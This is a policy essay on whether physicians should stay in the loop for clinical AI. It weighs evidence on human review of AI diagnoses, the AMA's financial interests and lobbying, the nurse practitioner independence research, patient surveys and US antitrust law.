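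Their explanation is partly deskilling and partly algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject found this tendency, which is strongest among highly trained experts. One of the five cardiologists in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* may be an example. That cardiologist missed many cases of a serious heart valve disease without AI and did no better with AI, while the other four improved. Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, as in the last row of the table at the start of this section. He told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that a physician who overrules such an AI is more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

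The arithmetic supports him if the AI is that accurate on the cases under review. But an AI can be better than physicians on average and worse for some kinds of patient. The JAMA paper acknowledges that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and on cases with unusual features. If a hospital knows where the software is weak, it can ask physicians to review only those cases. An average across 106 experiments can't show that such selective review would make care worse.

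The authors also compare medicine with chess, in which computers alone were outperforming the best teams of people and computers by 2017. However, chess players can see the whole position, whereas a diagnosis may have to be made without an important symptom that the patient didn't mention.

They forecast that superior autonomous AI will "likely be ready" for some, and maybe many, medical workflows by 2030. This is fairly modest, since software for diabetic eye screening has worked without a physician since 2018. The disagreement is mostly about how many other tasks will follow and who should decide whether an AI is ready.

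Raj Rattan, global adviser at the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors and dentists against complaints and claims, had already raised the same possibility. He pointed out in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (Rattan, 2025) that the case for a human in the loop assumes that the human is more reliable than the AI. Clinicians get tired, hurry and make mistakes, and he expected that they could eventually become "the weak link" as AI improved. He didn't think this had happened yet, because AI was still opaque and vulnerable to bias, and patients needed someone to discuss uncertainty and consent with them. But he suggested that the loop itself might need redesigning.

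### The replies

In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Owens (2026) reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, answered the JAMA piece by insisting that physicians have to be in the loop "as it is today". He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency department. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test is practising medicine, which he called "an art".

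Whyte's example of chest pain doesn't show that a doctor improves an AI's reading of the heart tracing. Most people with chest pain would surely want a doctor, but partly because someone has to examine them, give drugs and perhaps perform a procedure. Emanuel and his co-authors accept that robots can't do this physical work. If diagnosis is only a small part of medicine, that is a reason to keep doctors for the rest, but software could still make the diagnosis.

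A stronger reply, made by the physician Sumant Ranji in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, is that doing well at a measurable step in care doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which AI improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly objected that the JAMA authors' claim "remains unproven" without studies of real-world medicine. The JAMA authors largely agree. Emanuel blames the lack of such studies on unsettled rules about regulation, liability and payment.

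The Kenyan trial is just as much a problem for the AMA's position, because it tested AI that assisted clinicians. If better test scores are weak evidence that autonomous AI helps patients, they are also weak evidence that AI with a physician in charge does.

Another dispute is whether AI can get the facts from patients. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, pointed to an Oxford study in which laypeople using AI reached worse diagnoses than the AI did when given a doctor's written summary. In a reply published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing somebody else's symptoms. One turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a bad headache, which the actual patient would be unlikely to do. They also cite AMIE's success with patient actors. Their objection to the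 Oxford study is reasonable, but actors are easier to interview than patients, because they have a script and know what is wrong with them.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence is a study by Zeltzer of 461 real online visits. An AI questioned each patient and recommended treatment, then a physician who could see the recommendation made the decision. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* gives figures that appear to come from this study. The physician and the AI disagreed in 199 cases, and in 111 of these at least one recommended something inadequate or potentially harmful. The physician's recommendation was worse in 71 of those 111 cases and the AI's in 40.

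If every disagreement was an override, the physicians improved 40 decisions and made 71 worse. They were closer to the first of the two reviewers at the beginning of this section than to the second. But this counts against human review only if the physicians read the AI's advice before deciding. Online urgent care for common complaints is also a favourable setting for AI. The study concluded that a well-designed tool could improve clinical decisions, not that AI should replace the physicians.

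Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two of the physicians behind the 2024 GPT-4 trial, accept in the Annals of Internal Medicine that AI can match or exceed physicians at some diagnostic tasks (summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). But they argue that choosing a treatment also means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and there may be no correct answer. Guidelines come from trials whose participants may be healthier than the patient or want different things. A woman of 85 with several illnesses might reasonably refuse a drug that would lengthen her life but make her dizzy every day.

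This is a good objection to software that applies guidelines mechanically, but a weaker one to software that asks the woman what she wants. She could also use the AI's information to make the choice herself, and the values that matter are hers, not her doctor's. A doctor who has known her for years may notice that she is saying what her family wants to hear, but a covering doctor who has never met her lacks that advantage.

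A physician can recognise when a patient doesn't fit the usual pattern and depart from the standard advice. But AI may have learned from more descriptions of a rare disease than the number of cases she will see in her career. Testing both on patients with unusual combinations of illnesses would be more useful than assuming that either is better with such patients.

Finally, Parsons and Rodman argue that a clinician who is accountable for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system "with nothing to lose". That is probably true, although worrying about blame can also make clinicians defensive. They add that this accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision. Few of the rushed reviews that insurers and busy hospitals rely on would meet that condition. The argument is therefore much stronger for a physician who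 works through a few difficult decisions with her patients than for one who signs hundreds of routine ones.

### Making oversight work better

One popular proposal is for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode recommends this in JAMA Internal Medicine and wants developers to build it into their software. The experimental results are discouraging. In Schlicker's study, participants who judged first did no better overall, and in the final block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. In Everett's trial, physicians who judged first scored slightly lower overall, though that difference could be due to chance, and 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps.

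Recording a judgement first may still be worthwhile for other reasons. It makes clinicians practise the skill, and it leaves a record of what they would have done without AI, which a hospital needs to find out whether review helps. The AI should also work without seeing the clinician's answer, because otherwise its agreement isn't independent confirmation. In an exploratory analysis of Everett's trial, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but in only 3% when it went first.

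Another common proposal is for the AI to explain its recommendations, but the evidence for this is also poor. Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 US clinicians on cases of sudden respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check.

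Making errors easier to correct may therefore work better than explaining them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer mistakes when each correction took extra effort. Yet many hospitals let staff accept a recommendation with one click but make them write a justification to reject it. They could instead ask for a short reason in both cases or in neither. The experiment wasn't medical, so hospitals should check that making overrides easier doesn't also lead to more wrong ones.

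Planted errors would measure how well a particular reviewer checks. Airport security software already uses a similar method, inserting images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. If a hospital planted 100 errors among a reviewer's cases over several months, it could estimate her correction rate to within about ten percentage points. It would have to intercept any errors she missed before they reached a patient. It should also include correct answers that look odd, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything suspicious would seem excellent. The experiments by Dratsch and Qazi successfully used planted errors to measure performance, but neither tested whether planting them regularly makes clinicians more careful.

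Hospitals could measure override rates much more cheaply, but they are as weak as evidence here as they are for insurers' reviewers. The two reviewers at the start of this section overrode the AI 80 and 70 times, but one added 20 errors and the other removed 30. To find out whether a reviewer adds or removes errors, independent experts could judge a random sample of disagreements without knowing which answer was the AI's. They could also judge some cases in which the reviewer and the AI agreed, because both may have been wrong. If reviewers added errors in one type of case and removed them in another, the hospital could change which cases it sent them.

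Individual reviewers will also miss faults that only show up across many patients. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor the software's performance, since they can track changes over time and differences between groups of patients. A hospital that sees 300 odd results in a week can suspend the system, even if each doctor saw only three and blamed bad luck.

Ehsan and colleagues tried a design that lets clinicians learn from each other. They added a display to the radiation planning software that showed who had changed a plan, when and why. The design hid these records from managers and kept them separate from performance scores, so that staff could disagree with the AI without worrying about their evaluations. The researchers report that the display helped staff stay critical of the AI, but their evidence was mainly what staff told them, and they didn't measure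 errors.

A study of medical students in China suggests that regular practice without AI, the most obvious remedy for deskilling, may not be the best way to learn. Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 496 students to different kinds of help with difficult cases, then tested them on one hard case a week after the help ended. Among the 389 students in the analysis, 24.6% of those whose AI had only asked them to explain their reasoning diagnosed the case correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers from the start and 9% of those who had no AI. The test was only one case, and the result may not apply to experienced doctors, who are trying to keep a skill rather than learn it for the first time.

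To find out what works for experienced doctors, researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to do one colonoscopy in five without AI, then compare their unaided detection rates a year later with those of colleagues who always used it. Endoscopists might miss more polyps when working without AI, so the patients would need to agree to that risk. Practising on recorded colonoscopies would avoid the risk, but it wouldn't exercise the skill of steering the camera to where the polyps are.

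## Do these rules protect patients or the profession?

Reviewers often fail to improve on the output of accurate software, so critics say that rules still requiring a physician exist to protect physicians' work and income.

### The charge of self-interest

Licensing laws can keep incompetent people away from patients, but they also limit competition, which lets licence holders charge more. Doctors' organisations have spent decades opposing wider powers for nurses, pharmacists and optometrists, and have fought psychologists over the right to prescribe. The AMA reports that in 2025 it and its member societies blocked nearly 100 bills that would have expanded what physician assistants, pharmacists, optometrists and others may do. The AMA planned to increase its grants for these campaigns to $1 million in 2026.

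AI could compete with all of these professions at a lower price. The AMA wants physicians to oversee clinical AI and to review insurers' denials. Since June 2026 it has also wanted practising physicians to hold majority ownership of medical practices, according to Medical Economics' *AMA to corporate overlords* (2026). There is a patient-safety argument for each policy, but each also makes physicians harder to replace. Psychologists' organisations have a similar incentive when they ask legislatures to keep chatbots out of therapy.

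The most serious accusation is that such rules keep care from people who have none. Hodges (2026) writes in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* that the shortage of clinicians creates "urgent demand" for AI that makes decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Suppose 10,000 people with high blood pressure have no doctor, and treatment by software would prevent 30 strokes a year but cause five serious drug reactions. The five patients could complain, sue and talk to reporters. If the software were banned, nobody could say which 30 strokes it would have prevented. Legislators would therefore hear much more about harm from the software than about harm from the ban.

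### When nurse practitioners gained independence

Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with at least a master's degree who can diagnose illness and prescribe drugs. By 2024, 30 states let them practise without a physician's supervision (Ahn, 2025, *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*). Physicians had warned that this could lead to wrong diagnoses and prescribing errors. States changed their laws in different years, so economists can compare those that had changed with those that hadn't.

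Economists who examined insurance claims found that strict supervision rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by between 3% and 16%, and found no evidence that they made care safer or better. Letting nurse practitioners work independently also raised their wages and lowered physicians', so physicians had a financial reason to oppose it, whatever they believed about safety. The Mercatus Center, which generally favours deregulation, reports that barring physician assistants from prescribing raised costs by more than 11%, or about $109 for each person in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

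Most of the research on health is also favourable to nurse practitioner independence. Traczynski and Udalova (2018), in *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, found more routine check-ups, better care and fewer emergency visits for conditions that good primary care can usually control. A newer national analysis, *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, found fewer non-urgent emergency visits.

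Ahn's results are mixed. After nurse practitioners gained independence, patients with three or more chronic conditions saw them more and physicians less, and diagnoses of diseases such as diabetes and arthritis rose. But people rated their own health slightly lower, the sickest patients went to emergency departments more often, and there was little evidence that nurse practitioners followed antibiotic guidelines more closely. People may rate their health lower after learning that they have diabetes, so the lower ratings don't necessarily mean worse care.

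The AMA publicises a study less favourable to nurse practitioners. Chan and Chen's *The Productivity of Professions* (2022) compared them with physicians in the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the US armed forces. The study used chance differences in which clinician patients saw, with data covering 1.1 million cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Productivity varies between physicians and NPs, economists suggest*. Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer and had 20% more preventable hospitalisations within 30 days. Their care also cost 7% more, or about $66 per patient, according to the AMA's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*. Moving a quarter of patients from physicians to nurse practitioners would cost the system a net $129 million a year, even though nurse practitioners earn about half as much.

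However, performance varied more within each profession than between them. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time, according to the abstract of *The Productivity of Professions*.

All these findings can be true at once. Chan and Chen studied patients who had already reached an emergency department and would have seen a clinician either way. The research on state laws measured effects across whole populations, including people who might not otherwise have seen one. Nurse practitioners could be somewhat worse than physicians at treating the same patient and still improve a state's health by treating more people.

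### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The same distinction applies to software. An AI renewal helps the man in rural Utah who can't find a doctor if it is better than running out of tablets. For a woman whose family doctor can see her tomorrow, the AI would have to be as good as that doctor. A rule that requires a physician in both cases may protect her but could leave him without his tablets.

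Most studies of state laws did not find the harm that physicians had predicted, so the research is also a reason not to take their warnings about competitors on trust. But it can't show that any AI product is safe, because it is about nurse practitioners, who had degrees, licences and experience with patients before they gained independence. They can also examine patients and be sued for malpractice.

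Software could also help more people, because a company can serve another million patients much faster than a university can train another thousand nurses. A state could get similar evidence on AI prescription renewals by introducing them in some counties a year before others and comparing hospital admissions.

### The AMA's financial interests

The AMA defines a qualified human as a physician, which excludes every nurse practitioner, including those who would outperform the physician on duty. A fairer test would be whether someone can catch the software's mistakes. It would admit some nurse practitioners and pharmacists and exclude some physicians. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians, who also wanted AI to support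 professional judgement and not replace it. The researchers suggest involving pharmacists where AI influences medication. Several of them have backgrounds in clinical pharmacy, which they acknowledge could have affected their interpretation, so physicians aren't the only profession with an interest in who counts as qualified.

The AMA also earns most of its money from products it sells rather than from its members. It reported revenue of $536.4 million in 2025. Membership dues provided $33.0 million, or 6%, while royalties and credentialing products, which include licences to use the CPT billing codes, provided $340.9 million, or 64%. The unit that sells coding books and digital content, including licences, kept $267.5 million of its $296.4 million in revenue after costs. The AMA says that licence fees go towards creating and maintaining the codes, according to Healthcare Dive, but the unit's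 90% margin leaves plenty of money for other activities, such as lobbying.

AI services that insurers pay for usually need these codes as well. The 2027 edition has 299 new codes, ten of them for AI (Twenter, 2026, *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*). This gives the AMA a reason to welcome AI, because more billable services make the codes more valuable. A standard licence costs a medical practice $82.50 a year plus $18.50 for each user (AMA, *Royalty Rates for 2026 and 2027 Annual Releases of Specified Content*), whether a physician or a program performs the service. The AMA's royalties therefore benefit from any AI that insurers pay for, but many of its members would lose income if that AI worked without them. An AI company that charges patients directly may threaten both the royalties and the members' incomes, because it might need neither a physician nor a code.

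The AMA has a stake in AI companies too. It owns Health2047, which has launched thirteen companies, nine of them still operating. Their products include AI tools for cognitive rehabilitation and medical images. Health2047 had not yet made a final sale of any of them, and it cost the AMA $16.3 million in 2025. If one succeeds, the AMA could profit from a market whose rules it helps to shape.

In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare asked for comments on alternatives to CPT and to the AMA committee that recommends what services are worth, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The agency referred to longstanding concern about reliance on "a private organization with such an obvious conflict of interest", as quoted in the *Complaint* (2026) by PatientRightsAdvocate.org, which is suing the AMA for the right to publish the codes free of charge. The American Urological Association interprets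 Medicare's proposals, which include several of the agency's own codes, as a sign that Medicare may move away from the AMA's system (*CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary*). If it did, the AMA could lose income and influence over how Medicare pays for AI.

### The replies

Defenders of the professional bodies can point out that many of their demands cost other people money. The AMA wants chatbot companies to detect suicidal users, direct them to help and submit to FDA review if their products treat mental illness, according to Medical Economics. Few physicians would earn more from better crisis detection. The campaign against insurers' denials is less clear evidence of good motives, because doctors often lose a fee when an insurer refuses a treatment.

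The AMA's panel has also acted against some physicians' interests. It created the code that lets clinics bill for diabetic eye screening done by software without an ophthalmologist. Ophthalmologists lose work to this software, while family doctors' clinics can earn money from it. Because physicians' financial interests in AI differ, a vote in the AMA's House of Delegates won't always favour keeping every task for a physician.

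Another reply is that doctors' duties are much older than AI. Ranisch and Salloch explain that vulnerable patients need trust and confidentiality because the expert treating them has more power. The need remains when the expert is software. But this is a reason to impose those duties on whoever provides the care, and a legislature could impose many of them on a company. Ranisch and Salloch also describe how medicine largely gave up paternalism in the late twentieth century, as patients gained the right to decide for themselves. So long-standing professional norms can change, sometimes for the better.

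Judging medical AI also takes expertise, as when members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards objected to automated renewals of the heart drug flecainide. That is a good reason to consult physicians, but not to give them a veto. Drug companies know more than anyone about their own drugs, but the FDA still decides whether they may sell them.

### What patients say they want

As Henry notes, the AMA's John Whyte called trust "the foundation" of medicine in an article about Utah's pilot. Surveys suggest many patients don't yet trust AI. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 US adults how they would feel if their own health care provider "relied on artificial intelligence to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments". Sixty per cent said they would be uncomfortable and 39% comfortable. But 40% thought AI would reduce the number of mistakes providers make,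 compared with 27% who thought it would increase them. Some people evidently expect AI to reduce mistakes but would still be uncomfortable if their provider relied on it.

The question left open how carefully, if at all, a provider who "relied on" AI would check its answer, and it didn't mention cost or waiting times. ChatGPT had been available for only a few weeks, so most respondents had little experience of such systems.

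In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson and colleagues (2023) instead asked about 2,700 US adults to choose between a human specialist and a clinic that used AI, after reading a story in which they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea. After weighting to represent the US population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI. Among attentive respondents, the odds of choosing AI were 48% higher if the primary care doctor in the story explained that it had proved more accurate. This is better evidence of what patients would choose, but even those who chose AI had a primary care doctor in the story.

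People were much more reluctant about therapy. In the Pew survey, 79% said they would not want to use an AI chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. The remaining fifth or so is close to the 24% who later reported having used large language models for mental health.

If most patients prefer a human, governments should make sure they can see one. That preference is a weaker reason to forbid AI to the minority who would choose it. But allowing AI could make it harder for other patients to see a human if cheap software led insurers to stop paying for human care, so a law might need to protect the choice itself. A more useful survey would ask people, "Software could renew your blood-pressure prescription today, and a doctor could do it in three weeks. Which would you choose?" Researchers could vary the wait, the price and the error rates.

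### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and many members of a professional body compete with each other. But people may legally join together to ask the government for a law that would hurt their competitors, even if their only motive is profit. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s.

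A professional body has less protection from antitrust law when it uses its own rules. *American Medical Association v. FTC* concerned the AMA's ethics code, which restricted how physicians could advertise and on what terms they could work for health plans. The Federal Trade Commission ruled in 1979 that these restrictions illegally suppressed competition. An appeals court largely upheld the commission's order, and in 1982 the Supreme Court split four to four, which left the order in force. The AMA could still adopt reasonable ethical rules against deceptive advertising.

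In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, chiropractors challenged an AMA rule against associating professionally with "unscientific practitioners". A federal judge found in 1987 that the AMA had organised an illegal boycott, and an appeals court agreed in 1990. The AMA argued that it was protecting patients, and the judge accepted that this concern was genuine and was its main motive. But the judge found that the AMA hadn't shown that the concern was objectively reasonable throughout the boycott, or that it couldn't have protected patients with less restriction on competition, for example by educating the public.

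State licensing boards can break antitrust law too. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. Dentists had complained about these services, mostly because of their low prices. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

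The table applies these cases, and two related ones, to AI.

| Act | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AMA asks Congress to stop chatbots from treating mental illness | Low | This is lobbying |
| Utah's licensing board asks the state to suspend an AI pilot | Low | State officials make the decision |
| One physician refuses to work with an AI clinic | Low | She has no agreement with her competitors |
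| The AMA tells members to refuse patients referred by AI services | High | This resembles the boycott in *Wilk* |
| Members refuse those patients until a legislature bans the services | High | In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who boycotted court work to win higher fees from a city government |
| Radiologists pack a private standards meeting to vote down rival software | High | In 1988 the Court denied immunity to makers of steel conduit who had done this to plastic conduit |
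| A board of practising physicians orders AI companies to stop, without state supervision | High | This resembles the North Carolina case |

Nurses' unions have more freedom to act together because US law exempts most collective bargaining by employees from antitrust rules. Physicians who own their practices generally lack that exemption.

An ethics rule against signing an insurance denial without reading the patient's record would carry some legal risk, since it would slow reviews and raise insurers' costs. But it would be much easier to defend than a boycott, because it clearly protects patients and lets insurers hire anyone who will read the record. A rule setting a minimum fee for each review would almost certainly be illegal.

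### Telling protective rules from protectionist ones

Motives are hard to prove, and a selfish rule can still help patients. It is easier to examine how a rule works. The reasoning in *Wilk* and the research on nurse practitioners suggest four tests:

1. Does the rule accept any person or product that meets the required standard?
2. Does it specify what evidence would be enough to relax it?
3. Could another rule protect patients as well while restricting competition less?
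4. What happens to patients who would otherwise get no care?

The AMA wants a physician to review every insurance denial that software recommends. The reviewer must work in the relevant specialty and hold a licence in the patient's state. This demand partly fails the first test. The specialty matters, but a surgeon licensed in Nevada can judge a Utah patient's broken hip as well as one licensed in Utah. The state licence does let Utah's board discipline the reviewer. An experienced pharmacist could also judge some disputes over drugs as well as most physicians. The demand fails the second test too, because the AMA hasn't specified how accurate software would have to be before it could refuse care alone.

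The rule does better on the other two. Random audits would restrict insurers less, but they would find many wrongful denials only after patients had gone without treatment. The rule also wouldn't deprive anyone of care, because software could still approve treatment. The main idea therefore protects patients, and the AMA could make it more protective by accepting any clinician who is competent to judge the treatment.

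The other proposal, Tyroch's model law, would bar AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It fails all four tests. No product could qualify, however well it performed, and no evidence would end the ban. A state could protect patients with less restriction by approving software one drug at a time. The law would also leave the man in rural Utah without a prescription.

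The wording also protects only physicians. In a state where nurse practitioners prescribe independently, a company could argue that its software was legal because it substituted for a nurse practitioner. A law written to keep patients safe would apply the same standard to replacing a physician or a nurse practitioner.

Legislators could keep Tyroch's caution without the permanent ban by giving software a narrow licence that the state can withdraw and requiring the company to provide a human clinician to anyone who asks. Physicians would still have a large role, because the state would need their help to set the standard.
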